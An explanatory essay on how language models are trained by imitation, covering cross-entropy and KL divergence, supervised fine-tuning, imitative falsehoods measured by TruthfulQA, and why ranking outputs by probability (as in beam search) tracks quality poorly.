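# Imitation Training of Text Models and the Missing Standard for Ranking Their Outputs

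## How a text model is trained by imitation

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and it can write by repeatedly choosing one. The program is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of the weights by imitation training, in which they collect texts that people have written and adjust the weights until the network gives those texts a high probability. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most language model training builds on imitation. Developers use it in a long first phase on general text and a shorter second phase on chosen examples. It also affects any later training, which starts from the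 model that imitation produced.

The examples show what people write but don't indicate which of two possible texts is better. How much this omission matters depends on exactly what the training procedure optimises, which takes a little mathematics to state.

### Tokens and the probability of a text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one may take several. For simplicity, the examples below treat every word as one token.

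The model uses the tokens so far to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1. Course slides from Waterloo NLP give the example of "The cat sat on the", where a model might assign 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "bench" and 0.01 to "dog", with the remainder spread over all the other tokens.

The probability of a whole text follows from these single steps. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

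p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Any distribution over sequences of tokens can be factorised this way. The product is the likelihood the model assigns to the text. It is tiny for all but very short texts, so in practice people usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The model uses the same next-token prediction to write text. A procedure called decoding, which is separate from training, picks a token from the model's distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes the distribution for the next token.

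### One step of training

The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that really occur in the example:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the example is "The soup was too salty", and take the first word as given. The probabilities here are invented.

| The model reads | Next word in the example | Probability it gave that word | Negative log |
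|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The soup | was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The soup was | too | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The soup was too | salty | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, so the model gives this continuation a likelihood of one in ten thousand. The negative logs add up to 9.21 and average 2.30, which is the loss. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) offers a handy way to read such numbers: a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. (The average in question is a geometric one, which is why a single word at 0.01 weighs so heavily.)

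The left-hand column of the table always holds the true words of the example. After "The soup was", the model may have put most of its probability on "delicious", but the next row still starts from "The soup was too". Practitioners call this teacher forcing. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its definition of fine-tuning, and slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the same arrangement for training in general. The model therefore never has to continue its own text during training, although it always does so in use.

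The next step is to adjust the model to lower the loss. Suppose that in the last row four words share all the probability: "hot" at 0.40, "salty" at 0.25, "thick" at 0.20 and "cold" at 0.15. Each probability is computed from raw scores, and calculus gives a simple rule for changing those scores. The score of "salty", the word in the example, rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, here 0.75. Every other word's score falls in proportion to that word's probability. With a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use, "salty" rises from 0.25 to about 0.49 and "hot" drops from 0.40 to about 0.25. The loss on this row falls from 1.39 to 0.72. In a real network, training cannot change the scores directly, so it makes small changes to the weights that produce them, using many examples at once.

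The push in that step is strongest when the model gave the actual next word a low probability, so "soup", at 0.01, gets a push of 0.99. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning and adds that these large updates can be disruptive. "Hot" lost more than any other word, even though "The soup was too hot" is a good sentence, because the model had given it a high probability and this example used a different word. Training on a document that does contain "too hot" would raise the probability of "hot" there.

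### Where the pushes balance

What does this tug-of-war settle on? Write q(x) for the share of the examples that consist of the text x, and p(x) for the probability the model gives to x. Two lines are enough:

average log-likelihood of the examples = Σ q(x) log p(x) = −H(q, p)

H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first line equates the cross-entropy H(q, p) with the negative of the average log-likelihood, so lowering one raises the other. (This average is over texts, while the loss above averages over tokens, which only divides the total by a different constant.) The second line splits the cross-entropy into two parts. H(q), the entropy of the examples, measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. The other part is the forward KL divergence from the examples to the model, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Minimising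 the loss, maximising likelihood and minimising forward KL are therefore equivalent. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses this decomposition to describe fine-tuning as a projection whose target is the member of the model family closest, in forward KL, to the source of the examples.

Suppose 70 percent of texts beginning "The soup was too" continue with "hot" and 30 percent with "salty". A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly has a loss of 0.61 at this point, the lowest possible. A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.9 and "salty" 0.1 has a loss of 0.76, and the difference of 0.15 is the forward KL. A model that always answers "hot" has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to "salty", which does occur.

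Those true frequencies are unknown. Most long texts occur only once in any collection, and the hope is that the network learns regularities that carry over to texts it has not seen. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) describes this in terms of an implicit teacher, an unknown distribution over continuations that can be observed only through samples. This limits the choice of objective, because reverse KL, the same measure with q and p exchanged, requires the teacher's actual probabilities, which ordinary text does not supply.

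Their paper also contains a prediction that is easy to test. If a network with the standard output layer is trained until the loss stops falling, the average entropy of its next-token distributions should equal its loss on the training data. A model that cannot match its examples should therefore end up too uncertain, by exactly the remaining divergence. Real training runs usually stop earlier, so the identity might well have failed in practice. Zucchet and Linderman checked it on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and intermediate versions, and found that it held closely after each of the two phases of imitation, on the data each model had last trained on. They conclude that pretrained models err more by leaking probability onto text outside the data than by being overconfident about common text. The familiar description of forward KL, that it penalizes a model for missing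 what the examples contain, thus seems to hold for real language models as well as textbook cases.

### The same loss on different text

Training begins with pretraining on text that is mostly web pages, with some more carefully chosen material. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates, because lists of quiz questions are common documents. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a real example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives a sentence that breaks off before the name of the US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush and then continues on to the governor of Florida.

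The second phase, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the pre-trained model to answer prompts. Developers assemble prompts with suitable responses and train the model on them, using the same loss as in pre-training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that "Supervised fine-tuning is no different from pre-training", which is right as far as the objective goes.

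In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), unlike in pretraining, developers usually compute the loss on the response alone, so that the model learns to answer users and not to predict their prompts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that masking the prompt this way improved performance significantly. Fine-tuning also uses smaller steps and smaller batches. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2 used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a pretraining batch held 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens each, or about four million tokens, while a fine-tuning batch held 256 prompts.

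An exercise in the same chapter shows how much changing the training text can do without changing the objective. It trains a small OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a collection of about ten thousand examples written by people. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops when it has finished.

SFT is still the usual first step after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which each specialist model goes through SFT on high-quality data from its field and then reinforcement learning, which trains it to obtain a high score. The developers then merge the specialists into one model using a reverse KL objective.

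### Behaviour cloning

Outside language modelling, imitation training has an older name, behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a program to predict the expert's action from the situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that next-token prediction fits this scheme exactly. The situation is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action changes the situation only by adding that token to the end. With a logarithmic loss, behaviour cloning in this setting is the standard pretraining objective, and SFT differs only in the demonstrator, the person or model whose behaviour is cloned.

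The correspondence is useful because the theory of imitation specifies what the learner lacks. The formal setup of Foster and colleagues includes a reward function, which measures how well things went, but the learner sees only what the expert did, never the reward. The learner succeeds if it does about as well as the expert on this hidden reward, and the theory allows any expert, including a bad one.

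SFT can be seen as reinforcement learning in which every example text gets a reward of 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, each receives a reward r, and training follows the average of r · ∇log p, where ∇log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make that text more likely. In SFT, training follows the average of ∇log p over the demonstrator's texts. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) compares the two formulas and classes SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, one that learns from text the model did not write. But the reward is the same for a brilliant example and a careless one, so it gives the model no basis for preferring either. Texts that are absent from the examples lose probability whatever their merits, simply because the total has to stay at 1.

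### What a ranking criterion is

Imitation training lacks a ranking criterion, meaning a rule for deciding which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, regardless of how often each appears in the examples. A model's probabilities also rank outputs, but that ranking derives from how often people write things, and a ranking criterion must not depend on that.

Chess has such a rule. Suppose that in a certain position 60 percent of recorded players take a pawn, while 5 percent find a sacrifice that wins by force. A perfect imitator of the records takes the pawn 60 percent of the time. But the rules of chess define checkmate, and so they define what makes one move better than another. If both moves are played out many times against a strong opponent, the sacrifice will win more often, however few people chose it, and counting the wins requires no one's opinion. The count may need to be long,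 because a single game is weak evidence about a single move.

Essay writing has no equivalent of checkmate, no built-in procedure that decides which of two essays on the same question is better. Readers often have firm views, but the judgment is their own. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments with an early language model, similarly observes that nobody can write down a simple rule for what makes a poem or tune good. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasted such tasks with the board game Go, The Decoder reported. He asked what the objective reward would be for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous technical question or telling a joke. He thought such a reward was possible in principle but hard to come by.

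People can supply the comparisons themselves, and a reward model can learn to predict them, but the imitation loss uses neither. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* used pairs of responses, one good and one bad, and for imitation it trained only on the good one. The ranking determined which text went into training, but the loss did not compare the two responses.

Models trained by imitation can still write essays that readers think well of, as they did of the demonstrators' essays. Imitation training doesn't specify which of two outputs is better, so where does the quality of the model's essays come from? And is it worth also giving the model a criterion for ranking outputs, given that any criterion people can write down or learn may be wrong?

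## Why imitation sets no standard of quality

The case that imitation training cannot settle which of two outputs is better runs in four steps.

1. The cross-entropy loss depends on only two things: how often each text occurs among the examples, and how probable the model makes it.
2. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those frequencies.
3. How often people write something is a different matter from how good it is.
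4. Therefore the best possible imitator writes good and bad text in the proportions in which people wrote them.

Steps 1 and 2 follow mathematically from splitting the loss into entropy and forward KL divergence. Step 3 is an empirical observation. Frequency and quality are surely related, since most people who name a country's capital name the right one. But the argument requires only that more frequent text is sometimes not better, because in those cases training still follows frequency.

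A perfect imitator reproduces the whole range of quality in its examples, so it occasionally writes something brilliant, about as often as people do. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that a model trained this way generates only average text.

### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose a collection holds 100 texts that name the capital of Australia. Sixty of them say Canberra, which is right, and 40 say Sydney. Compare a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 with one that is 99 percent sure of it. Their losses, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are:

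−0.6 · log 0.6 − 0.4 · log 0.4 = 0.67

−0.6 · log 0.99 − 0.4 · log 0.01 = 1.85

Nearly all of the second model's loss comes from the 40 Sydney texts, each of which has a loss of 4.61. Anyone with a question about Australia would rather ask the second model, but training would turn it into the first. The table also includes models between these two and a second collection with the proportions reversed.

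| Probability the model gives Canberra | Loss if 60 texts say Canberra | Loss if 40 texts say Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 2.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 2.77 | 1.85 |

The right-hand column has the same values as the left-hand one, in reverse order. If someone swapped the two names throughout the collection and also swapped the two probabilities in the model, the loss would stay the same, but the result of a test of truth would change, because Canberra would still be the capital. In the formula, the two names are only interchangeable labels with counts attached, so it contains no criterion for truth.

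If 60 of 100 training texts correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and the rest name Sydney, a developer can easily prevent the wrong answer by having the system always output the most probable one, instead of sampling answers in proportion to the texts. The system is then right more often than the people who wrote the texts. But if only 40 of the texts are correct, the same method makes the system answer Sydney every time, so it is wrong more often than they were. The developer cannot tell from the training which case applies to a given question.

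### Whether networks lean towards the truth anyway

Real networks never reach the optimum in step 2, so imitation training might still favor correct answers. A network of limited size has to find regularities in its training text. Correct answers follow from a single set of facts or rules, while mistakes are often haphazard, so correct answers might be easier to learn even when they are no more common than mistakes.

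Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training networks from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59 percent, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. This was a modest lean towards the truth, and the smaller networks did not show it on the same problems.

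The lean disappeared when the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule. Networks of four sizes then gave the correct solution the higher probability in 43.5 to 48.8 percent of pairs, and Krestnikov traces the shortfall from 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter. For networks of up to 3 billion weights, the share was almost exactly half. When he trained a network on 40 correct solutions for every 60 false ones, it gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs, and with 20 to 80 it did so in 90 percent. A version of the experiment on Wikipedia text is close to the capital-city example. He made false copies of paragraphs by consistently replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, for example. Networks trained on an even mix gave the true paragraph the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs.

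Krestnikov's single-author preprint covers small models and mostly mathematics. He withdrew several claims from his first version after discovering that the usual comparison, of the correct answer with just one wrong answer, had greatly exaggerated the lean. His networks did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different construction (by about 56 percent to 44), and he can't explain why. Still, his main contrast bears directly on the argument. Many people answer Sydney for the same reason, that it is the bigger and more famous city, so the mistake isn't random. Popular misconceptions are generally like this, and they resemble the errors that his networks failed to filter out.

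### Grave errors and trivial ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identified another problem, which affects models that imitate imperfectly. Maximising likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

Suppose the training text contains "The hearing starts on Tuesday", and the model gives "starts" a probability of 0.1 and "begins" 0.7, then "Tuesday" 0.1 and "Thursday" 0.7. "Starts" and "Tuesday" each add 2.30 to the total loss, although a reader given "begins" would still understand the sentence correctly and one given "Thursday" would miss the hearing. If the writer had chosen "commences" and the model had given that word 0.01, the harmless mismatch would have added twice as much to the loss as the wrong day.

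Imitation training does not give important words more weight than others. This would matter less with unlimited data and a large enough network, since the model would learn both the facts and the writers' habits of style, but no actual network gets that far. Training reduces the errors that contribute most to the loss, and a common habit of style can contribute more than a rare but essential fact. A developer could give important words more weight, but someone would first have to decide which words are important, and that is a judgment of quality that does not come from the examples.

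Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, repeat this diagnosis for fine-tuning in general. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they add that the objective pushes the model to put probability on every response in the training set, including the poor ones. If 50 of 1,000 example summaries contain an invented fact, a model that imitates the set accurately will invent facts in about 5% of its summaries. To address this, Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's comparisons between summaries instead.

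### Misconceptions in practice

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this argument in *TruthfulQA*. They coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood on the training text. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 instead of 152,643. This is not an imitative falsehood, because hardly anyone writes that answer. The error comes from learning the examples poorly, so a bigger model should make fewer errors of this kind. But Lin and colleagues predicted that a bigger model would repeat imitative falsehoods more often, because it imitates better.

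Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. For 437 of these, they tried out candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this check. The three of them then scored the models' answers, counting an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even if it was just "No comment".

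The best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. As predicted, the share of truthful answers fell as models grew, from 37.0 percent for the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, to 20.4 percent for the largest, with 175 billion. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's output was that mirrors are pieces of glass that reflect light, while the largest model's was seven years of bad luck.

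GPT-Neo/J's score fell from 43.6 to 26.8 percent as model size increased, even though these models played no part in selecting the questions. The decline therefore can't be explained by the inclusion of many questions because GPT-3 had failed them. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those, so the phrasing did not cause the decline.

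A bigger worry about the scoring is that small models often got credit for uninformative answers. The share of GPT-3's answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size, from 14.2 to 18.2 percent. The decline in truthfulness was therefore partly due to larger models giving fewer evasive answers. Evasiveness doesn't explain all of it, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which scores the probabilities of fixed answers and leaves no room for evasion.

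The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the TruthfulQA team's early 2025 update, reports that scores now seem to improve with scale even for base models, though the team was unsure how far this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model compared and now an old one, was probably close to the human level.

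Other models score lower. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores of 67.0 percent for Qwen2-72B Instruct and 51.6 percent for Gemma 2 27B. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an instruction-tuned model answered 61.1 percent of the questions both truthfully and informatively. The corresponding figures from 2021 were 21 percent for GPT-3 at its most truthful and 87 percent for the person, although the scoring may not be comparable.

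There is some reason to doubt these later numbers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers one true and one false option. Models scored very similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not exploited the flaw much. It is harder to rule out that the questions leaked into training data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) refers to evidence that models were trained on the benchmark, in which case a high score may partly reflect memory.

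The evidence conflicts on whether the improvement came from adding a standard to imitation. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that its base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, but improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. OpenAI had not checked the RLHF data for the test questions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the reverse in other models, whose multiple-choice accuracy fell by 25 percent on average after the full RLHF procedure. Most of the decline came from the supervised fine-tuning step, which is itself imitation. Human preferences do not necessarily favour the truth either, so the results must depend heavily on which examples and comparisons the developers collected.

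The reversal for base models is the more interesting result because it refutes a simple reading of the argument, in which better imitators must be less truthful. Step 4 is only the claim that a perfect imitator produces each continuation of a prompt as often as people write it. It doesn't specify how much the model can infer from the prompt.

### What a predictor may know

The claim that imitation has no standard of quality can mean three things. The first is that the loss contains no ranking criterion, which the example of the swapped city names shows. The second is that the model's probabilities are not a ranking criterion, which is true by definition. The third is that the probabilities don't track quality in practice. This has to be measured case by case, and it may often be false. On exam questions, for instance, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally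 matched its chance of being right.

Imitation training does not imply the last reading, that the model learns nothing about quality. Suppose 40 of the 100 texts about Australia come from atlases and 60 from casual posts, and that 39 of the atlas texts and 21 of the posts say Canberra. The overall split is still 60 to 40, so a model that ignores the source can reach an average loss of 0.67 at best. A model that recognises the source can give Canberra a probability of 0.975 after an atlas-like opening and 0.35 after a casual one, which lowers its average loss to 0.44.

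Imitation training favours a network that can distinguish reliable writers from unreliable ones, because this helps it predict what they will write. Such a network holds information closely tied to the truth, but the loss rewards it just as much for naming Sydney as Australia's capital when imitating a careless poster as for naming Canberra when imitating an atlas.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pushes this thought much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that language models are trained to predict human error, which is not the same as being prone to it. An actress who plays a careless person has to guess which mistakes that person would make, and if she guesses correctly it doesn't mean she is equally careless. He adds that prediction can be harder than writing. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes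 themselves. Its writer only had to multiply, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it. (His title rejects the word "imitator", but he is describing the same training. "Imitation" here refers to the examples and the loss, and leaves open what goes on inside the network.)

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn from it. The commenter argued that random errors are hardly worth the effort of predicting. For systematic errors, emulating the process that produced them may often take the fewest resources, and a network that does this would share the misconception instead of recognising it as one. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitating people cannot produce abilities beyond theirs, and the commenter agreed that this claim is wrong. I think the objection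 is sound as far as it goes. A network could learn what is true from the task, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular network has.

Experiments with prompts can change a model's output without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model with several prompts. With the default prompt, a list of ordinary trivia questions, 20.4 percent of its answers were true. A "helpful" prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1 percent, and a "harmful" one lowered it to 12.5 percent. The same network could evidently produce text of very different reliability.

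Answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent with the helpful prompt, so most of the gain in true answers came from noncommittal replies. The network had learned how a cautious person answers, which is useful, but the prompt did not uncover much expert knowledge. Larger models may well have more to draw out. Even then, someone has to decide to ask for an expert and recognise what an expert sounds like, so the prompt adds a preference that the training did not supply. It is also unclear whether one can simply prompt for excellence. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* doubts that labelling texts with star ratings and prompting for five stars would work, on the grounds that quality is subtler than author or genre.

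*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identifies a direction in the internal activations of the base Llama 3.1 8B model that separates true statements from false ones. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to an output. When the researchers used this direction to intervene in fine-tuned versions of the model, it flipped answers between true and false about as well as directions found in those versions themselves. Pretraining by imitation had evidently already produced an internal representation that tracks truth.

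*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's internal signals to choose between candidate answers. On three chat models, the method beat choosing by likelihood on every dataset tested. This shows that a network can contain information about truth that its probabilities don't reflect. It doesn't show what imitation alone achieves, because these models had also been through later training.

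There are limits to what such methods can recover. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tests an "observer" that reads a model's internal activations and flags likely errors. It works on errors in general, but on TruthfulQA questions that the models had answered wrongly and with confidence, it scored 0.499 for one model and 0.568 for another, where 0.5 is chance. The observer is built to detect failures of prediction, and a model that fluently repeats a popular falsehood has not failed at prediction. A different method might do better, but a signal built to detect poor imitation cannot be expected to catch this kind of error.

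## How well probability ranks outputs

A model trained by imitation gives each of its outputs a probability, and these probabilities put the outputs in an order. If that order followed quality closely enough, a developer could prefer the more probable of two texts without a separate ranking criterion. Two small examples show how choosing the more probable text can go wrong even when the probabilities are exactly right.

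If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although few people would expect to see it. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) makes this point with a similar coin. All heads has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it practically never happens. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and the chance of getting one of them is 8 percent.

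Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, but splits that probability among ten equally good wordings at 6 percent each. The other 40 percent goes to a wrong answer that is always worded the same way. The wrong answer is then the most probable text, so a developer who always picks the most probable text never gets a right answer, even though sampling would give one 60 percent of the time. The Canberra example avoided this problem because each answer had only one name. To rank answers rather than wordings, a developer has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that give the same answer. This is easy when the answer is a city, harder when it is an explanation, and makes little sense for an essay.

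### Searching for the most probable text

Developers of translation systems used to look for the most probable output, usually with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and drops the rest. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, recount that researchers in translation and image captioning found that output got worse when the beam was widened beyond a certain point. If probability tracked quality, a wider beam should only have improved the output, because it overlooks fewer probable texts.

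Even a wide beam search can miss the most probable output. *On NMT search errors and model errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) ruled out such errors by using an exact search, which always finds that output. Meister and colleagues report that it was often the empty string, a translation with no words.

Each additional word lowers the probability of a text, so a model can rank the empty string above a good translation. In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word and 0.7 to each word of a good twenty-word translation. The translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty string's 0.001.

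In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) studied open-ended writing, where the prompt leaves much more freedom. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, the openings of web documents held out from its training, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. The table compares these passages with human-written text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns the text high probability. A text counts as a loop if it ends in a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row.

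| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding (always the top token) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The beam-search text's perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.68 per token, compared with about 0.08 for the human text, so the model ranks the beam-search passages far above the human ones. One beam-search passage, which continues a news story about unicorns, repeats the name of the national university of Mexico over and over. Holtzman and colleagues traced such loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. With beams of 64 or more, the most probable continuation was to stop at once, as with the empty translations.

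Holtzman and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid stating the obvious. Human writing seldom stays with highly probable words for long, because readers learn little from words they could guess. They therefore doubted that larger models trained with the same word-by-word objective would solve the problem. Other researchers changed the training, for instance with an "unlikelihood" loss that penalizes repeated tokens.

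"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposes nucleus sampling, which at each step samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. This excludes tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Plain sampling rarely picks any particular one of them, but it picks from the group often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling therefore uses probability as a guide to quality, but only to discard the worst candidates.

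Excluding a model's low-ranked tokens also excludes some that human writers use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) took human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news, and checked how highly five open models released between 2019 and 2024 ranked each token. The writer's token was ranked first only about half of the time. About 18 percent of the writers' tokens fell outside the model's top ten, and 8 percent fell outside the top fifty. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, 42 percent of tokens from content words such as nouns and verbs fell outside the top ten, compared with only 12 percent of tokens from function words such as "the" and "of".

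A low-ranked word is not necessarily a good choice, and the writer may have had a fine alternative among the top ten. But a probability cutoff does not distinguish a rare word that fits exactly from one that makes no sense, which Garcés Arias and colleagues see as its basic limitation. High-probability text can also still be poor with newer models. In one of their examples, beam search with Llama 3.1 produces a text in which an army officer commands the first, second, third and fourth battalions of the same regiment in successive years.

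### Ratings against likelihood

Searching for the most probable output tests only the top of the probability ranking. To test more of it, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 passages covering a wide range of likelihoods and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this decline the likelihood trap.

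The study's sample continuations show what text on either side of the turning point looks like. For a prompt about a phone menu that steers callers towards email, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 is a string of garbled names, one at −86 is reasonable, and one at −23 mostly copies the prompt. The passages were 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

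With only 100 passages, averaged in groups of five, the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the shape of the curve is more informative. More probable passages were better on average up to the cutoff that Zhang and colleagues set at the turning point, and less than 0.5 percent of ordinary samples had a log-likelihood above it. Ranking by probability therefore separates sense from nonsense quite well. It fails when someone looks for the most probable text, as one would with a trusted measure of quality.

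Meister and colleagues proposed an explanation for the peak's location. In information theory, the information in a text is its negative log-probability, and a model's entropy is the average information in the texts it produces. Their expected-information hypothesis is that text readers find human-like contains close to this average amount of information. Text with much less is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. Similarly, 100 tosses of the coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, have an entropy of 67.3 nats. A sequence with 60 heads contains exactly that much information, while all heads contains only 51.1 nats.

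To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned one model to write stories and used another that summarises news articles. They generated text with seven decoding methods, some at more than one setting. Five annotators scored 200 examples per method and task from 0 to 7, rating stories on fluency and naturalness and summaries on quality and accuracy. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The information content of the human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the entropy, while that of the worst-rated stories tended to be far below it. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average scores than texts outside that range.

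Fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts had more information than the interval allows, because most of the decoding methods favour probable text, so the experiment barely tested whether such texts are worse. More fundamentally, an information content near the model's entropy is at best a requirement for good text, since ordinary samples from the model, including bad ones, also tend to have it. A summary that gives the wrong day for a hearing can carry as much information as one that gives the right day. The hypothesis corrects the ranking of the most probable texts, where ranking by probability was most misleading, but it doesn't determine which of two typical texts is better.

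Locally typical sampling, a decoding method based on the same idea, keeps the tokens whose information is closest to the entropy at each step. When Garcés Arias and colleagues compared it with nucleus sampling at matched settings, both methods excluded 8.8 percent of the tokens that human writers had chosen. At its strictest setting, locally typical sampling excluded 54.9 percent. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about whole texts, but it suggests that people often choose individually surprising tokens.

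In the same study, human quality ratings of 300 texts had a rank correlation of only 0.097, which was not significant, with a detector's estimate of the chance that a machine wrote the text. The detector computed this estimate from predictability and variety of vocabulary together. The estimate is not the text's likelihood, so the correlation is only weak evidence about how well likelihood ranks texts. The average ratings by method are more relevant. On a scale from 1 to 5, beam search got 2.00, contrastive search, which penalises repetition, got 2.30, and the human texts got 3.26.

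### What the training promised

A defender of imitation can reply that these problems come from developers choosing the most probable output, not from a failure of training. Training aims only to match the frequencies in the examples. Matching them doesn't guarantee that the single most probable text will be good, just as an accurate model of the coin doesn't make all heads a typical result. A translation model may even be right to give the empty string a small probability, if a few of its examples had missing translations.

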